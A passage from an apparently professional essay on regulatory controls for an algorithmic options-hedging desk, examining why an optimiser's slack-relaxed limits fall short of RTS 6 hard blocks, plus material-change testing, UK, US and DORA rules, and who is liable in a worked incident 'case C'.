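### Why a limit with slack is not a hard block

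Zhang's barrier limits act automatically before every order, like the hard blocks that RTS 6 requires, but they don't meet the standard because the optimiser can relax them.

ESMA says a trader must not be able to get past a hard block, either directly or by a route such as slicing the order. Under Article 15(6), a firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the trade and a designated person must authorise it. In case C, the optimiser used 20 contracts of slack, and the order left 15 milliseconds after the filter had read its inputs, without anyone verifying or authorising it.

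A block has to stop an order whatever the reason for it, and in case C the order still went out. A defender of the filter could argue that ESMA is worried about traders, and that no trader chose to use the slack. The optimiser relaxed a limit in case C because the limits couldn't all hold, and with a high enough penalty it does so only then, but the filter still didn't block the order. Case B shows a further weakness, because anyone who can edit the penalty can loosen the position limit while the screen still shows a cap of 500.

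Slack isn't a soft block either. ESMA recommends that a trader should have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order again. The optimiser uses slack without a trader's confirmation, and any alert about it comes after the optimiser has chosen the trade.

The firm therefore needs a separate hard block behind the filter. Article 15(5) already requires firms to block orders that "risk compromising" their own risk thresholds, which would naturally include a desk's position cap. Such a block would have refused the purchase in case C and left the desk at 520. At the next step the rate cap would have allowed the required sale of 10, so the excess would have peaked at 20 contracts instead of 30. Like a freeze on trade size, the block should refuse only orders that increase an excess.

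RTS 6 also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on. A limit of 1,000 executions would stop this desk's hedging about 17 minutes after the open. ESMA accepts that some controls don't suit some strategies, or that another control may already do the same job, but a firm that omits a control must justify this in its annual self-assessment. A filter that can relax its own limits would be a weak justification for omitting a maximum order size.

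### Retraining, recalibration and testing

Under RTS 6, a designated person must review every material change before it goes live, but the regulation doesn't define "material". ESMA interprets the term broadly to cover any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA's examples include retraining a machine-learning component, changing a risk threshold and replacing a data feed.

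Retraining is clearly a material change, because it changes the function that chooses the trades. Small recalibrations are harder to judge, and ESMA warns that they can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a firm retests only when a cap moves by more than 5 per cent from the previous week's, ten weekly increases of 4 per cent would take a cap of 500 to about 740 without a test. Comparing each new cap with the last tested one would trigger a test at the second increase. For a controller, the firm can compare the current version's proposals with those of the last tested version.

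ESMA's guidance on calibrating pre-trade controls lists reinforcement learning among the technologies whose risks firms should consider. ESMA expects firms to document how they set each limit, using quantitative data, and to count how often each control fires. If a filter in front of the control works well, the control will rarely block anything. A count of zero could therefore mean that the limit is sensible, that it is far too loose, or that someone has switched the control off. A daily test of the control can at least rule out the last possibility.

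ESMA's good practices include measuring market impact during the day and updating the limits to match, and testing controls after each recalibration, before they go live. These two are hard to follow together. A desk that updated its limits every minute would have 390 recalibrations to test in a 6.5-hour day. It could do both only by testing the updating rule in advance, over the whole range of limits the rule can produce. The firm should also test in advance how the filter responds to an emergency cut like the one in case C, because the market risk team can't wait for a test before lowering a cap.

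ESMA bases its expectation that algorithms be explainable on Article 2 of RTS 6, which requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Article 2 does not require a reason for every trade. A compliance officer could meet the standard by understanding how a hedging algorithm generally responds to a larger position, even if they could not explain why it proposed 50 contracts rather than 45.

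### The AI Act and the UK's rewriting of EU rules

The EU's AI Act currently adds little for a hedging desk. ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though the list is reviewed annually. A trading system might still have transparency duties if it interacts directly with people, but a program that sends futures orders to an exchange doesn't do so. The Act's requirement for automatic event records applies to high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to the hedger. The five-year order records required by the trading rules remain the more demanding duty.

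In the UK, no replacement for RTS 6 appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. The wholesale-markets section of the FCA's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), a list of planned rule changes published in May, doesn't include one. A later consultation would move parts of the related standards RTS 1 and RTS 7 into the FCA's own rules and revoke RTS 8, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. The FCA amended Article 9 of RTS 6 in October 2025, mainly by changing cross-references, and left the duty to validate unchanged. Since the UK is replacing inherited EU rules one at a time, a firm should check the current text before relying on an article number.

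### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's August 2025 review examined how ten firms comply with RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but there were weaknesses in the arrangements around them. For example, some controls had no clearly documented owner.

Some firms hadn't written down what counts as a material change. In some cases the inventory of algorithms didn't state who was allowed to operate each one, and boards received no information about new deployments. If an inventory doesn't name the approved operators, reviewers investigating an incident can't tell from a trader's name in the log whether that trader had permission.

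Some of the better practices would suit a learned controller. Certain firms checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, which is the best way to test the definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. That makes someone accountable for each change, but a manager who signs off dozens of recalibrations a week may stop reading them, much as Citigroup's traders stopped reading warnings. I expect the search for misclassified changes to find more problems than senior approval would.

 

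The sample was small, with only ten firms, and none was a bank hedging an options book. The FCA remains interested, however. Reed Smith's *FCA outlines focus areas for buy side and sell side firms* (2026) lists algorithmic trading controls and the use of AI in decision-making among the FCA's priorities, and reports that firms should expect tests of whether their arrangements work in practice.

### US rules on market access and records

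In the US, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give clients access to one. The SEC applied this rule in the Knight Capital case. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that look erroneous, and it must have direct and exclusive control over them. A hedge fund's broker therefore needs its own checks even if the fund runs a safety filter. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

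The SEC's Rule 17a-4 generally requires brokers to keep order records for three years and the main trading ledgers for six. As in Europe, these duties apply to orders and trades, and they don't seem to cover a proposal that a filter trims inside the same system.

Neither rule covers the trades in the running example if the contracts are S&P 500 futures. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates those, and its general retention period is five years. The SEC regulates options on the index itself, so a desk that sells the options and hedges with futures has to satisfy both. The simplest solution is to keep one set of decision records for the longest period that applies to any record in the set.

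### Which incidents a firm must report

A firm's own definition of an incident is usually wider than the law's. DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a firm's network and information systems and harm its data or services. Firms must record all of these events but have to report only the major ones, which they identify by criteria such as the clients affected, how long the disruption lasts and the cost.

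A firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The filter's log doesn't show when the firm became aware of the incident or when it classified it, so the incident file should record both times and who classified the incident.

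Case C probably isn't a DORA incident, because every system did what its settings required. The stale feed that showed a position of 400 instead of 480 is a better candidate, since it affected data integrity, but one refused order would hardly make it a major incident.

DORA doesn't apply in the UK, which has its own new rules on reporting operational incidents. TLT's *FCA regulatory priorities 2026* (2026) lists policy statement PS26/2 as the main FCA document. RTS 6 separately requires firms to tell their regulator promptly about material security breaches, which would include an outsider changing a limit.

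### When a senior manager is liable

The duties in RTS 6 fall on the firm, even when it buys the software from a vendor. ESMA expects a firm to be able to suspend a vendor's algorithm without the vendor's consent. The UK goes further than most countries in also holding individuals responsible.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can act against a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for that area at the time, and that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. A bad outcome or a signature on an approval form is not enough to prove this. Firms must also certify each year that staff below senior manager level who approve trading algorithms are fit to do so.

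A case outside trading gives some idea of what "reasonable steps" can involve. In 2023 the PRA fined a former chief information officer of TSB Bank £81,620 under a related conduct rule over a failed move to a new computer system. The bank had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready, and the PRA found the executive hadn't done enough to check them. A manager who approves a hedger on the developers' word alone takes a similar risk.

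The FCA has proposed letting firms notify it of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that this could let unsuitable people into senior roles. Under the proposal, a firm's own records of who was responsible for what would matter more.

### Who is responsible for case C

The log of case C supports three findings with some confidence: the position cap and the rate cap together produced the purchase, the filter was running a known version with limit set 18, and a named person's account lowered the cap under a numbered approval. The log identifies the account, not who used it, so attributing the change to the named person is only as reliable as the firm's control of passwords.

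Whether each person is at fault depends on what they knew, what they had the authority to do, and whether they had a reasonable alternative.

| Role | What the records show | What would suggest fault |
|---|---|---|
| Controller developer | The version and its proposal of 50 | A better proposal would have changed the trade |
| Limit owner in market risk | The cut in the cap, its time and its approval number | The owner ignored a warning or skipped a required check |
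| Operator, here the trader | No action before the purchase | The trader had time to act on an alert and didn't |
| Approving manager | The filter version approved, with a name and date | The manager never asked whether the limits could conflict, or overruled someone who had |

The controller's developer has the best defence, because the replay ruled out the controller's proposal as a cause. The controller did propose the earlier purchase of 40 that led to the conflict, but that trade was within the limits then in force.

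The trader's defence is nearly as good. The purchase came too soon after the cut in the cap for anyone to react, and the desk was back at its cap within seconds. The defence would be weaker if the same conflict had set off alerts all week and the trader had closed them unread.

The event wouldn't have happened if the limit owner hadn't cut the cap, but lowering a cap is market risk's job, and a delay would have made the outcome worse. The owner would be at fault only if the danger was visible. With the desk at 520 and a last trade of 40, any cap below 540 makes the two limits conflict, and the screen for changing limits could calculate and display that figure. If it did and the owner ignored it, the owner shares the blame. If nobody built that feature, the responsibility moves to the people who designed and approved the system.

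That leaves the approving manager, who accepted a filter in which the rate cap could override the position cap. Whoever designed the filter shares the responsibility. If that was the controller's developer, the good defence above covers only their work on the controller. Simulating a cut in the position cap would have exposed the problem in an afternoon, so it was reasonable to ask for that test. The approval record shows that the manager signed, but the test reports and emails from that week would show whether anyone raised the problem.

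Even then, the manager would be liable under UK law only if the firm had broken a requirement. The most likely breach is of Article 15(5), if no control behind the filter checked the position. If a working gateway had refused the order, the design would still be poor, but the firm might not have broken any requirement.

These answers would change if the incident happened again. After the first review, the developer, the limit owner, the trader and the manager would all know that a cut in the cap can force the filter to buy. If the next decision record listed the same filter version and the same two limits, the log would show that nobody had fixed the problem, and the owner of the corrective action would have to explain why.
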